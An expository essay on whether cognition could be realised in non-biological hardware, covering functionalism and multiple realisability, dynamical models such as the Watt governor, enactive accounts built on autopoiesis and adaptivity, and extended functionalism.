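# Can cognition be realised in non-biological hardware? The question under dynamical and embodied accounts of mind

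## What would it mean to realise cognition in non-biological hardware?

Cognition is the general name for perceiving, learning, remembering, deciding and acting with a purpose. The only undisputed examples of things that do this are living organisms. Philosophers have long asked whether something that is not alive, such as a silicon computer or a robot, could do the same. They usually put the question in terms of realisation. A physical system realises a mental state when its being in some physical condition amounts to its having that mental state. Philosophers still dispute the exact nature of this relation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* notes, but the rough idea is enough to follow the arguments.

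Since the late 1960s the common view has been that very different physical systems could realise the same mental state. It developed alongside the idea that the mind is something like a computer program. Dynamical, embodied and enactive accounts instead describe cognition as a continuing interaction of brain, body and surroundings, and it is not obvious that the older arguments still hold under that description.

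### Putnam's argument and functionalism

In the 1950s several philosophers proposed that sensations are brain processes, in the way that water is H2O. As Polger (2024) points out in *Multiple Realizability*, everything that is water is H2O, and vice versa. So if pain is a particular kind of brain state, creatures must be in that state whenever they are in pain, and only then.

Hilary Putnam attacked this proposal in a 1967 paper, reprinted as *The nature of mental states* (1975). He argued that the brain-state theorist must identify pain with one physical-chemical state that the brains of a mammal, a reptile and an octopus can all be in. Any extraterrestrial capable of pain must be able to be in it too, because the identity is supposed to be a law of nature. Putnam thought this was possible. Octopus and mammal eyes have nearly identical structures, although they evolved from different kinds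 of cells, and parallel evolution might conceivably have produced a single physical correlate of pain everywhere. But he considered this a very ambitious hypothesis, and the theory requires such a correlate for every psychological state. If a mammal and an octopus can both be hungry while the physical-chemical state behind the hunger differs between them, the theory is false. The theorist could reply that "the mammal's state or the octopus's state" counts as one physical state, but Putnam dismissed this move as ad hoc.

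David Lewis had a better reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a lottery. Each draw has only one winning number, but that number can be 61 one week and 03 the next without contradiction. Similarly, pain could be one thing in human nervous systems and another in those of molluscs. Lewis saves a kind of identity theory by accepting that pain can have more than one physical basis, which is the point that matters here.

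Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state. He described an organism as a probabilistic automaton, a system with internal states, sensory inputs and motor outputs. A "machine table" gives the probability of each next state and each output for every combination of current state and input. In an invented example, a system in state A that receives a signal of dehydration passes into state B with probability 0.9 and moves towards water with probability 0.8. A and B can be any physical states that are related to each other, and to the inputs and outputs, as the table specifies. On this hypothesis, a creature can feel pain if it has the right kind of table, and it is in pain when its inputs fall within a certain subset. Putnam added that the right kind of table would include something like a preference ranking that places those inputs very low, and some ability to learn from experience. The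 creature would also need sensors that normally signal damage to its body.

His evidence was mostly about how people recognise such states. Nobody would call an animal thirsty unless its behaviour seemed directed towards drinking and it stopped once it had drunk enough. Similar behaviour in two species is some reason to suspect a similar functional organisation, and a much weaker reason to suspect similar chemistry.

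Putnam treated pain as a state of the whole organism, not of its brain alone. He left open how the inner states are physically realised, but took the physical make-up of the sense organs and motor organs as given. His original argument therefore lets the material vary only between the senses and the muscles, and assumes a particular body.

Functionalism is the general doctrine that grew out of this work. It holds that a state's causal role makes it the mental state it is. On this view, pain is whatever state tissue damage typically causes and that in turn causes distress, a wish for relief, crying out and nursing the injured part. Computers supplied an analogy. A "copy" command runs on many kinds of hardware, and Polger observes that no single physical process occurs in all of them. If mental states are like software in this respect, then brains are one kind of hardware among others. Putnam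 put the point strongly: "We could be made of Swiss cheese and it wouldn't matter" (quoted in Harrison, Rorot and Laukaityte 2022, *Mind the matter*).

The cheese would have to be suitably organised, and this condition has caused functionalists a good deal of trouble. If the requirement is loose, far too many things meet it. Putnam himself later offered a proof that every ordinary open system realises every abstract finite automaton, and he gave up the computational theory of mind. Ned Block argued that if functionalists tighten the requirement by adding physical conditions, they deny minds to creatures that plausibly have them. Harrison and colleagues think few authors would defend the Swiss cheese version today. Even so, many people still picture cognition as software whose hardware doesn't matter.

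### Multiple realisability, substrate independence and medium independence

Much of the confusion comes from treating three different claims as one. Even careful writers use the terms for them interchangeably. For example, *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer* (2022) gives "medium independent" and "multiply realizable" as two names for one property of computers.

Multiple realisability, the most modest of the three, is the claim that physically different systems can realise the same mental or cognitive kind. Memory is a plausible case, since humans rely on the hippocampus for it and bees on structures called mushroom bodies. Most theorists treat this as an empirical matter, and apparent cases can fail on inspection. Experimenters once redirected the optic nerves of ferrets to the auditory cortex, and the animals could still see to some extent, which looks like one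 function with two different realisers. Sceptics reply, in Polger's summary, that the ferrets saw much worse than normal ones and that their auditory cortex had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex. So it is doubtful both that the function was the same and that the realiser was very different.

Substrate independence is the stronger claim that cognition does not depend on any particular kind of physical material. Thagard (2022), in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, treats it as a newer name for functionalism and lists brains, digital computers and force fields in space aliens as examples of what it would allow. Some supporters claim less. Nick Bostrom's formulation, quoted in *Universe creation on a computer*, covers only "a broad class of physical substrates".

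*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), following the philosophers Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, cautions that evidence for multiple realisability is not by itself evidence for substrate independence. An octopus brain is laid out very differently from a human brain, but both consist of living, metabolising cells, so more examples of this kind would leave open whether anything other than living cells can realise cognition. Rouleau and Levin (2023) argue for both multiple realisability and substrate independence in *The Multiple Realizability of Sentience in Living Systems and Beyond*, and the same caution applies to part of their case. They cite non-neural systems that anticipate reinforcement or avoid stimuli they have learned to associate with harm. Where these systems are organisms, they are evidence against the view that cognition needs neurons, but not against the view that it needs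 life. Rouleau and Levin also mention learning-like responses in non-living materials, such as networks of nanowires, which bear on substrate independence more directly, provided that the materials really perform the same function.

The argument then depends mainly on the example of the computer. Different materials can run the same program, but whether a program can capture cognition is a separate question, which more examples of computers do not help to answer.

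Medium independence makes programs portable. The philosopher John Haugeland introduced the term to the philosophy of computing in 1985 to describe formal systems, which consist of tokens and rules for manipulating them. Chess is the standard example, and the Open University's *Formal systems* notes that its pieces can be wood, plastic, ivory or steel. The material must have enough distinguishable states, and one must be able to arrange and change them as the rules require. Beyond that, in Haugeland's words, "nothing specific about the medium matters". Engineers have built working computers out of gears, flowing fluid, marbles and Tinkertoys.

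A property can be multiply realisable without being medium independent. Gualtiero Piccinini, a philosopher of computation, illustrates this with the mousetrap, which can be built in many ways, such as with a spring and a bar or as a cage with a door that drops. But as he argues in *Information Processing, Computation, and Medium Independence*, something is a mousetrap because it catches mice, and mice are a specific, concrete kind of thing. Corkscrews also vary in design, but each must be rigid enough to pull a cork out of a bottle. A computation does not constrain its material in this way, because its inputs and outputs can also take any physical form that preserves the right differences. Adding two numbers, for example, is the same computation whether voltages or beads represent the numbers. Piccinini's *Mechanisms, Multiple Realizability, and Medium Independence* (2020) defines a property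 as medium independent when it is multiply realisable and the inputs and outputs that define it are multiply realisable too.

So it matters a great deal whether cognition resembles the mousetrap or the computation. If thinking is transforming one pattern into another according to rules, then cognition is medium independent, as chess is. If cognition partly consists of dealing with particular physical things, such as food, heat, damage and one's own body, there may still be many ways to build a cognitive system, but each will have to handle those things, which will restrict what it can be made of. Piccinini thinks neural processes are medium independent because he takes them to be computations over features such as the frequency and timing of nerve impulses, which other media could carry.

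Mazviita Chirimuuta (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, objects that this conflates two kinds of abstraction. One can describe a brain abstractly by leaving out physical detail, as any model does. It does not follow that the brain implements an abstract mathematical object, which alone is medium independent by definition. Engineers designed digital computers to implement formal systems, whereas brains evolved and were not designed for that purpose. She seems right that a good computational model of a neural process does not settle whether the process is medium independent, but her objection does not show that the process is medium dependent either. Maley, in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, uses a related ambiguity in the term "medium independence" to argue against Piccinini's account of what computers are.

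### Having a property and simulating it

A system instantiates a property if it has that property, and simulates it if it represents the property or reproduces its pattern, which may or may not amount to having it. The difference hardly matters for chess, since a computer that works out legal moves and makes them is playing chess. It does matter for mousetraps, since a simulated mousetrap catches no real mice. Whether cognition is more like chess or a mousetrap in this respect depends on whether it is medium independent, which is why arguments about material so often turn into arguments about simulation.

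The distinction applies even between computers. A Dell can simulate an Apple, and it then computes the same function. But Piccinini notes that it does so with a different architecture and physical process, so in one good sense it is still not an Apple. This difference won't matter to someone who cares only about the function, but it will to someone who is interested in the process itself, as defenders of dynamical accounts tend to be.

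The same point can be made with a natural system such as a tornado. *Universe creation on a computer* considers the suggestion that a tornado's identity lies in a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. A solution is a mathematical object and belongs to no particular medium, so if a tornado were only a solution, air would not be essential to it. Most people will feel that this is wrong, and that a tornado is a movement of air that the equations describe. It is hard to say whether a mind is more like the tornado or the solution.

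### What counts as non-biological, and as cognition

Non-biological hardware is hardware whose working parts are not living cells, however it was assembled. An artificial system can therefore still be biological. Rouleau and Levin describe two such systems, both of which people design and assemble using living cells. In hybrots, cultured cells control a robot or a simulated body. Researchers make Xenobots by rearranging the non-neural tissue of developing organisms into new forms. If a hybrot learned something, that would show that cognition does not need a naturally evolved body, but it would not show whether cognition can be realised in silicon.

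Cognition also needs to be distinguished from consciousness, or sentience, the capacity for subjective experience. Putnam's favourite example, pain, blurs the two because it is a feeling, but his argument applies equally to hunger, and he meant it to cover psychological states in general. Researchers can test for learning or decision-making by defining a task and measuring performance, but they have no comparable test for experience. Rouleau and Levin, who believe that sentience may be common in nature, concede that a system that senses and acts in a loop could in principle produce the same outcomes without feeling anything. An argument that machines could not be conscious therefore bears on their cognition only if its reasoning applies to both, for example if it rests on what properties a material must have to support any mind.

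### The possible answers

One answer, functionalism as most people understand it, is that the material does not matter. On this view, anything with enough states in the right causal relations would have cognition in the full sense, including a digital computer running a suitable program. Rouleau and Levin similarly urge researchers to disregard a system's origin and composition and judge its cognitive potential by what it observably does.

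Another answer is that only the organisation matters, though those who give it often mean more by organisation than a machine table. Harrison and colleagues treat life as a form of organisation with no essential tie to carbon. It belongs to systems far from thermodynamic equilibrium that must keep acting to continue existing. A system made of metal or synthetic chemicals might qualify, but it would have to do the physical work of keeping itself going. A program that only describes such work might not count. On this view, material matters indirectly, because not every material can support the organisation.

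The last answer is that the living material itself matters. Thagard argues for a version of this view on the grounds that real information processing needs energy, and how a system gets and uses energy depends on what it is made of. He claims only that substrate independence fails in important real cases, not that it always fails. Chirimuuta also makes a claim about feasibility, that other materials would need prohibitive resources to match what living neural tissue does. Both positions are compatible with multiple realisability, since an octopus and a human may realise hunger in quite different ways and still both need metabolising cells to do it.

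## What is cognition on dynamical and embodied accounts?

Putnam's machine table describes a mind as a series of steps without specifying how long each one takes. Since the 1990s, a number of cognitive scientists have argued that this description misses something essential about natural cognition, which happens in real time and in a body that acts on its surroundings while they act on it. Some think the mathematics of change is an adequate replacement, while others include life in the definition of cognition, which makes the prospects for a cognitive machine look very different.

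### Dynamical systems

The shared vocabulary comes from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of change over time. A system's state is the set of values that affect how it will change, and a rule gives the change from each state. The state of a cup of coffee cooling in a room is one number, the coffee's temperature. A rough rule is that each minute the coffee loses a tenth of the difference between its temperature and the room's. In a room at 20 °C, coffee at 80 °C drops to 74 °C after one minute and 68.6 °C after two.

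The room's temperature is a parameter, a quantity that affects how the system changes but is not one of the changing values. The coffee approaches 20 °C whether it starts hot or iced, so 20 °C is an attractor. An attractor is a state, or a repeating cycle of states, that a system approaches from a range of starting points and returns to after a small disturbance.

Changing a parameter can move an attractor or destroy it. Scott Kelso's work on finger movements is the usual psychological example. A person who wags both index fingers slowly can move them in step or in alternation. As the pace rises, alternation becomes unstable, and at some point the fingers fall into step. The model that Kelso developed with Hermann Haken and Herbert Bunz has a single variable, the relative phase φ, which is 0° when the fingers are in step and 180° when they alternate:

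dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Here a and b are positive parameters, and the ratio b/a falls as the pace rises. Both patterns are attractors while b/a is above one quarter. Below that, only the in-step pattern is an attractor, so the model produces the switch without a separate instruction.

A dynamical account of cognition claims less the more broadly one defines "dynamical system". The cognitive scientist Randall Beer, in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, defines it as a set of times, a set of possible states, and an operator that takes the state at one time to the state at another. The states can be symbols and time can advance in steps, so the definition includes both Putnam's automaton and the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

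The philosopher Tim van Gelder, who did most to promote the dynamical view as a rival to computation, defined dynamical systems more narrowly. He and Robert Port wrote that dynamical and computational systems are "fundamentally different kinds of systems", a passage that *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* quotes and disputes. Van Gelder counted a system as dynamical to the extent that its behaviour depends on distances between states or on lengths of time. For example, hotter coffee cools faster, and how much faster depends on how much hotter it is. A Turing machine's behaviour, by contrast, depends on which symbol is on the tape, but no wrong symbol is nearer to the right one than any other.

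Someone can accept that minds are dynamical systems in Beer's wide sense and still be a functionalist of Putnam's kind. In *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, Beer considers the mathematical idea alone too weak to be a scientific theory of anything. That seems right. The substance has to come from claims about which quantities make up a cognitive system and how they affect each other.

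### The Watt governor

Van Gelder's best-known example comes from eighteenth-century engineering. Factory owners wanted their steam engines to run at a steady speed, but an engine tends to speed up when its load falls and slow down when its load rises. A device could correct this by measuring the speed, comparing it with the desired speed, calculating how far to move the steam valve, moving it and then starting again.

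James Watt's governor does the job without calculating anything. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each of which carries a heavy ball. The faster the spindle turns, the higher the arms swing, and a linkage closes the valve as they rise. The engine then gets less steam and slows, the arms drop and the valve opens again. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, give a standard equation for the arms, which they take from the mathematician Lev Pontryagin:

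d²ψ/dt² = (nω)² sin ψ cos ψ − (g/l) sin ψ − (b/m) dψ/dt

The angle of the arms from the vertical is ψ. The engine's flywheel turns at speed ω, and n is the gear ratio, so nω is the speed of the spindle. The first term on the right is the effect of the spin, which throws the arms outwards. The second is gravity, g, which pulls arms of length l back down. The last is friction, b, which slows the movement of balls of mass m. The engine has an equation of its own:

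I dω/dt = k cos ψ − G

I is the flywheel's resistance to changes in speed, G is the load, and k cos ψ is the driving force of the steam, which weakens as the arms rise. The arms and the engine are coupled, meaning that the engine's speed appears in the equation for the arms and the angle of the arms appears in the equation for the engine.

Setting all the rates of change to zero gives the steady state, in which cos ψ = G/k and (nω)² = g/(l cos ψ). Suppose the arms are 30 cm long and the load G is half of k. The arms then settle at 60° and the spindle turns at about 8.1 radians per second. If the load rises by a fifth, the arms settle at about 53° and the spindle at about 7.4 radians per second, roughly 9% slower. If the valve were stuck in its old position, the engine in this model would keep slowing until it stopped.

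The steady state is an attractor only if there is enough friction. It follows from the equations that bI/m must be greater than 2G/ω, where ω is the steady speed. Otherwise the engine speeds up and slows down without ever settling.

Van Gelder thought the imaginary device and the real one worked on different principles. The imaginary device measures, compares and adjusts in sequence, passing along symbols that stand for the speed. The governor has no such sequence, because the speed changes the angle of the arms at the same time as the angle changes the speed. Van Gelder argued that computation is therefore not the only way to produce well-adjusted behaviour, so one can't assume that cognition must be computation merely because nobody can imagine an alternative. He didn't claim that the governor thinks. His argument succeeds in showing what is possible, but it falls well short of showing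 that people plan a journey or do algebra this way. Van Gelder himself regarded his hypothesis as an empirical one about natural agents, and he left open whether digital computers could have cognition.

William Bechtel objected that the governor does contain a representation, because the angle of the arms stands in for the engine's speed and the valve responds to that angle. Baltieri and colleagues mention this reading and note that each speed corresponds to a single angle. That holds once the machine has settled, but while the speed is changing, the heavy balls lag behind and the same angle can go with different speeds. The arms are therefore a rather poor record of the speed when the governor makes most of its corrections.

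Baltieri and colleagues also rewrite the governor's equations using active inference, a theory in which agents act to reduce the mismatch between what they sense and what they predict. The governor then seems to predict the angle of its own arms and move the valve to make the prediction come true. They don't believe that it predicts anything, and they suggest that a theory which fits almost any system in this way may explain little about cognition. They add that one could just as well treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment. The equations therefore describe an interaction without identifying the agent, which a theory of cognition presumably has to do.

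### Agent, body and environment

Beer (1995), in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, starts by making that division. He models an agent and its environment as two coupled dynamical systems:

dxₐ/dt = A(xₐ; S(xₑ); uₐ)

dxₑ/dt = E(xₑ; M(xₐ); uₑ)

The agent's state is xₐ and the environment's is xₑ, and A and E are the rules by which these states change. The sensory function S turns the environment's state into influences on the agent, and the motor function M turns the agent's state into influences on the environment. The terms uₐ and uₑ are parameters that play no part in the interaction, such as the strength of the connections between an agent's neurons if these stay fixed. Sensory input alters how the agent is changing rather than simply putting it into a new state, much as room temperature affects how quickly coffee cools.

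One of Beer's simulated agents shows what the symbols can stand for. It moves left and right to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. It has seven distance sensors, and the activities of its fourteen artificial neurons make up xₐ. The position of the falling object relative to the agent is xₑ. S gives each sensor an input that grows stronger as the object gets nearer, and M turns the difference between two motor neurons' outputs into sideways movement. Beer set the connections with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varied them and kept the versions that scored well.

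The best agent averaged 97.08% over 10,000 random trials, on a scale that rewarded closeness to circles and distance from diamonds. It first centres the object in its field of view, then scans back and forth across it. If the object is a circle, the swings shrink until the agent is underneath, but if it is a diamond, the agent eventually makes a large movement away. The first half of the movement is much the same for both shapes, so what the agent senses at any point depends partly on how it has just moved. Beer concludes that the behaviour belongs to the whole coupled system and can't properly be attributed to any single part. This also fits one of the agent's failures. It always catches a diamond that starts exactly above its centre, because its body, nervous system and surroundings are all symmetrical and nothing makes it move to one side.

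Beer uses "embodiment" for the role of an agent's own body in its cognition, and "situatedness" for the role of its physical and social surroundings. Embodied accounts generally hold that a brain has less to work out because the body and the world do some of the work. For example, an unpowered mechanical walker with legs of the right length and weight will walk down a gentle slope without a controller. *Enactive artificial intelligence* (Froese and Ziemke, 2009) lists a related rule, "cheap design", among the design principles of embodied robotics. It recommends using the physics of the robot and its niche instead of adding more control.

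Ecological psychology, which James Gibson founded, emphasises the surroundings. Gibson argued that animals perceive opportunities for action, which he called affordances, by picking up information already present in light and sound. For example, when an object approaches, its apparent size divided by the rate at which that size is growing gives the approximate time to contact. If a ball looks 2° wide and is growing by 1° per second, it will arrive in about two seconds, and a catcher who is sensitive to this ratio need not work out the ball's distance or speed.

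None of this requires an agent to be alive. Beer (1995) describes an agent as fitting its environment when the path the two follow satisfies a given constraint. For the circle-catching agent, the constraint was a score that Beer chose, and nothing bad happens to the agent if it misses a circle. For Froese and Ziemke, the unsolved problem of embodied AI is how features of the world could matter from a system's own perspective rather than its designer's. They don't think that giving a program a robot body or a loop of sensing and moving solves it.

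### Self-production, closure and precariousness

The enactive account tries to explain where such a perspective comes from. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced it in their 1991 book *The Embodied Mind*. They described Rodney Brooks's robots, which ran on layers of simple behaviours, as an example of a "fully enactive approach to AI". Froese and Ziemke observe that many researchers would no longer say this. By the time they wrote, enactive theorists had put the organisation of living things at the centre of the account.

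The core idea comes from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who coined the word autopoiesis, or self-production, in the early 1970s. In Varela's formulation, an autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components. Those components must continually regenerate the network and make the system a distinct unit in the space where it exists. A cell meets both criteria. Its enzymes drive the reactions that supply the materials for new enzymes and for the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes and their materials close enough together to react. A car factory fails the first criterion because the cars it produces do not regenerate the factory. A crystal grows and has a clear edge, but it also fails the first criterion because no network of reactions inside it makes its molecules.

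The definition fits cells very well but is awkward for anything else. Varela therefore proposed operational closure, a more general property that a cell might share with, say, a nervous system, which does not manufacture itself in the same literal sense. A network of processes is operationally closed if every process in it depends on at least one other member to keep going and has at least one other member that depends on it. In an alga, photosynthesis depends on enzymes, and making those enzymes depends on the energy that photosynthesis supplies, so both processes belong to the network. Sunlight enables photosynthesis but does not depend on the alga, so it lies outside. The alga's waste heat also lies outside, because it depends on processes in the network but none of them depends on it. A closed network still normally needs a constant supply of energy and matter from elsewhere.

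The steam engine and its governor do not quite qualify. The governor stops if the engine stops, but the engine would keep running without the governor, though at a poorly controlled speed.

Closure alone is a fairly weak condition, since a ring of durable machines that keep each other switched on would meet it. Enactive theorists therefore add precariousness, which means that the processes would stop or decay if the rest of the network did not sustain them. An enzyme breaks down within hours or days, and a membrane that the cell no longer repairs eventually leaks. A robot's motors, by contrast, would still be intact after a year switched off. A network that is both closed and precarious has constitutive autonomy, which means that it generates and sustains its own identity and must keep doing so. This definition does not mention molecules, so it leaves room in principle for an artificial case.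 Even people who reject the computer analogy disagree about whether cognition requires this sort of self-production.

### Adaptivity and sense-making

Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out in 2005 that autopoiesis is all or nothing. A cell either continues to produce itself or it does not, and a cell about to starve is just as autopoietic as a well-fed one. So autopoiesis can explain why death is bad for a cell, but not why one living condition is better for it than another. A cell might also survive a disturbance without responding to it, purely because it is robust, as a rock is.

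Di Paolo introduced adaptivity to fill this gap. A system's region of viability is the range of states in which it can survive. An adaptive system can, in some circumstances, regulate its own states and its relation to the environment. When it gets close enough to the edge of the region, it distinguishes tendencies that lead towards the edge from those that lead away, and weakens or reverses the dangerous ones before they carry it over. The definition therefore concerns the direction in which the system's state is changing as well as the state itself.

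An imaginary cell moves 1 mm per minute along a line on which sugar becomes more plentiful towards the right. At each whole-millimetre mark, it takes in that number of units of energy per minute, and it uses 4 units per minute to stay alive. It starts at the 3 mm mark with 12 units, heading left, and dies if its energy falls to 2. One version of the cell keeps going, while the other has a rule to turn round when its energy is at 8 or below and fell faster in the last minute than in the minute before.

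| Minute | Intake without the rule | Energy without the rule | Intake with the rule | Energy with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 12 | – | 12 |
| 1 | 3 | 11 | 3 | 11 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 (turns round) |
| 4 | 0 | 2 (dies) | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | – | – | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | – | – | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | – | – | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | – | – | 6 | 6 |

The second cell has less energy in minute 5 than when it turned, but it does not turn back, because it responds to the trend in its energy and its losses are getting smaller. The timing of the turn also matters. If the rule took effect only at 5 units or below, the cell would still have 6 units after the third minute, continue left and die in the fourth.

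A thermostat also responds to a threshold, but someone else chose the temperature, and the thermostat is unharmed if the room gets cold. In the enactive account, the limit has to come from what the system itself needs to survive. The cell in the table only partly illustrates this, because an author picked the number at which it dies and it has no metabolism that could fail.

A real example is the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which swims in fairly straight runs of about a second, separated by brief tumbles that point it in a new, more or less random direction. It is too small to reliably compare the concentration of a chemical at its two ends, so it compares the current concentration with that of the recent past. When an attractant such as the amino acid aspartate binds to receptors on the cell's surface, an enzyme inside the cell becomes less active. This lowers the amount of active CheY,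 a signalling protein that causes tumbles by making the flagella, the rotating filaments that drive the cell, reverse. Runs therefore become longer when the concentration of attractant is rising. Meanwhile, other enzymes slowly attach small chemical groups to the receptors, which returns the signalling to its usual level within seconds to minutes, so the cell stops responding to a constant concentration. As a result, the bacterium drifts towards higher concentrations of the attractant without steering, a behaviour that biologists call chemotaxis.

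Enactive theorists use chemotaxis, such as a bacterium swimming towards sugar, to explain sense-making, in which an organism evaluates its encounters by what they mean for its own continued existence. A sugar molecule has its structure whether or not any organism is around, but it is food only for something whose metabolism can use it. On this view, the sugar gets its significance as food from the bacterium's way of staying alive, rather than being food already that the bacterium receives information about. The bacterium's swimming expresses that significance.

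Real bacteria only partly fit this account. In 1969 Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* mutants that cannot metabolise the sugar galactose still swim towards it, and that normal cells approach some chemicals they can hardly use at all. The receptors respond to the molecule whether or not the cell benefits from it. Many bacteria also have receptors that track the cell's energy supply, and these come closer to what Di Paolo described. In classic chemotaxis, though, much of the link between swimming and survival comes from evolution, because ancestors that approached these chemicals tended to do well. One can still say that the whole cell regulates its relation to its surroundings, but not every turn it makes reflects its present needs.

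### Processes at several scales

Some writers describe cognition as a multi-scale process, meaning that processes at different scales constrain one another. This is a stronger claim than that organisms have small parts inside larger ones, as computers also do.

In the bacterium, the speed of chemical changes to the receptors determines how far back in time its comparison reaches. This affects how long it runs and therefore where it ends up, which determines which molecules reach the receptors and how the receptors change next. The cell's metabolism powers the flagella and supplies the chemical groups that adjust the receptors, while swimming brings the cell to the nutrients its metabolism needs. Over a longer period, growth on plentiful glucose leads *E. coli* to make fewer flagella, so its environment changes the body it will later explore with. Signalling takes fractions of a second, while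 building new parts takes minutes or hours. Animals have similar loops with more levels. For example, a fall in blood sugar changes hormone levels, these alter the activity of neurons, the animal looks for food, and eating raises its blood sugar.

An ordinary computer also depends on its lower levels, and a program can't run if the transistors overheat. But the program doesn't normally rebuild the transistors according to what it has computed, and engineers take care to keep physical details from affecting the result. In an organism, there may be no level at which a process can be separated this cleanly from the physical details below it. Some molecular details may not matter, but anyone who wants to copy a cognitive system has to decide how many of the loops between its activity and its physical structure to include. A diagram of the brain's connections alone would leave out most of these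 loops.

### The accounts compared

People often use "embodied" and "enactive" loosely, and many researchers combine several of these views. Even an enactive account need not refer to life. Weinstein, Sakcak and LaValle (2022) state five enactivist tenets in *An Enactivist-Inspired Mathematical Model of Cognition* and build a mathematical framework around them that covers both artificial and natural systems. They treat brain, body and environment as inseparable and do not attribute symbolic representations with content to the agent. The last row of the table therefore describes the biological version of the enactive account, which most fully describes what a machine would lack.

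| Account | What it takes cognition to be | Does its definition mention life? |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamical | Change over time in a system of interdependent quantities, which may extend beyond the brain | No. Van Gelder's hypothesis is about natural agents, but the mathematics applies to anything that changes |
| Embodied | Activity in which an agent's body and its use of its surroundings do part of the work | Usually not. A robot can have a body in the required sense |
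| Ecological | Perceiving and acting on affordances by picking up information in the environment | It speaks of animals and their environments, but does not make self-production a condition |
| Enactive (biological version) | Sense-making by a precarious, self-maintaining system that regulates its interaction with its environment | Yes, through the organisation of living things, though not through any particular chemistry |

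## Can the same dynamics be realised in different materials?

An equation of motion does not specify what a system is made of, so a dynamical account of cognition seems to allow for minds made of non-biological materials.

Watt's governor and its engine have three changing quantities: the angle of the arms, the rate at which that angle is changing, and the speed of the engine. A competent electronics student could build a circuit with one voltage for each. Each voltage would come from an integrator, a component whose output voltage changes at a rate proportional to its input. The integrator for the angle receives the voltage for the angle's rate of change, and other components combine the voltages to make the inputs for the other two. Suppose one volt stands for 10° of arm angle, or for 1 radian per second of spindle speed. With the same arm length and load as in the earlier example, the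 circuit settles at 6 volts and 8.1 volts, which match the governor's 60° and 8.1 radians per second. If the student increases the load by a fifth, the voltages settle at about 5.3 and 7.4. If the friction is set too low, they swing up and down for ever, as the engine's speed would.

So iron and electronics can share an attractor, and even the way it becomes unstable. In *Can artificial systems become conscious?*, Schilling and Krauss (2026) infer from similar cases that organisation often determines complex behaviour more than material does, and they think consciousness is probably similar. One of their examples is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of squares that turn on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. The same patterns emerge whether a computer applies the rules or a person does so with pencil and paper. But the Game of Life is an easy case because it consists only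 of its rules, whereas a governor also has to regulate an engine's speed.

The student's circuit does not do that job, because it has no engine to control. To replace the governor on a real engine, an engineer would have to remove the part of the circuit that stood for the engine, then add a sensor to measure the engine's speed and a motor to move the valve. The result would realise the governor more fully, with the same dynamics and the same coupling to the world, but it would also restrict the choice of materials more. A stand-alone circuit could run ten times slower and still trace the same curves, whereas a replacement governor that slow might let the engine race before it closed the valve.

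### Extended functionalism

Functionalists can respond to embodied accounts by enlarging the system they describe. Clark (2008), in *Pressing the Flesh*, calls this extended functionalism. A mental state is still defined by its causal role, but the parts that fill the role may include the body and objects in the surroundings as well as the brain.

One of his examples is an experiment by Ballard and colleagues, in which people copied a pattern of coloured blocks on a computer screen. An eye tracker showed that they looked at the pattern surprisingly often, for instance both before and after picking up a block. When a program changed a block's colour while they were looking elsewhere, they usually didn't notice. Ballard and colleagues concluded that people picked up a single fact with each glance, either the colour or the position of the next block, and left everything else on the screen until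 they needed it. Looking at the pattern served the same function as fetching an item from memory in a computer, so a functional description of the task has to include eye movements.

Wheeler (2010), in *In Defense of Extended Functionalism*, argues that functionalism needs only a small adjustment to allow for a mind that extends beyond the organism. The traditional version refers to sensory inputs and behavioural outputs, which suggests that the mind stops at the organism's edge. Wheeler refers instead to the inputs and outputs of the system, wherever its edge may be. He also relies on Andy Clark and David Chalmers's 1998 parity principle, under which a process outside the head is cognitive if we would call it cognitive without hesitation were it inside.

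Three imaginary accountants show how much variation Clark would permit. Ada works through columns of figures quickly by writing down intermediate results and looking back at them. Adder, a snake-like creature, carries out the same procedure by wriggling on a touch screen that produces symbols it can feel. Odder performs internally some of the steps that the others perform externally. An extended functionalist can say that all three have the same mental states as far as accounting is concerned.

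A given state is therefore still multiply realisable, and in more ways than before, but realising it requires reproducing more. Someone who copied only what happens in Ada's brain and left out the paper would have part of a procedure that doesn't work without the rest.

Functionalism alone also cannot show that any such system exists. *EC and multiple realization* (2010) makes this point against Wheeler, distinguishing the claim that extended cognition is possible from the claim that it is actual. *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind* defines the extended mind by the stronger claim that, in the actual world, the realisers of some mental states include more than neurons. Similarly, if functionalism is true, a silicon mind is possible in principle, but it remains to be shown that any particular machine has the right organisation.

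### Does a humanlike mind need a humanlike body?

Lawrence Shapiro draws almost the opposite lesson from research on embodiment. In *The Mind Incarnate* (2004) he argues against the idea that a humanlike mind could exist in a very different body. One of his main examples is depth perception. When a person moves their head 10 cm to the side, an object one metre away shifts by about 5.7° and an object five metres away by only 1.1°. The brain can use this difference to judge distance, but only if the head moves, so Shapiro considers the movement as much a part of seeing as neural activity. He also argues that the brain's procedures for judging depth would fail in a creature with differently arranged eyes. He concludes that nobody can fully describe human vision without describing the human body, and that a creature with another kind of body will have another kind of vision.

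Clark accepts the facts but finds the conclusion ambiguous. If it means that the brain's procedures take advantage of the body, extended functionalists agree. If it means that only a creature with our body could make the visual distinctions we make, he thinks it is false, because a different brain and body could divide the same steps between them differently. It might also mean that seeing would feel different in another body, which is a claim about consciousness. He allows that some experiences, such as hearing a sound as coming from the left, may be inseparable from a readiness to act, but he sees no reason to think they require a particular body.

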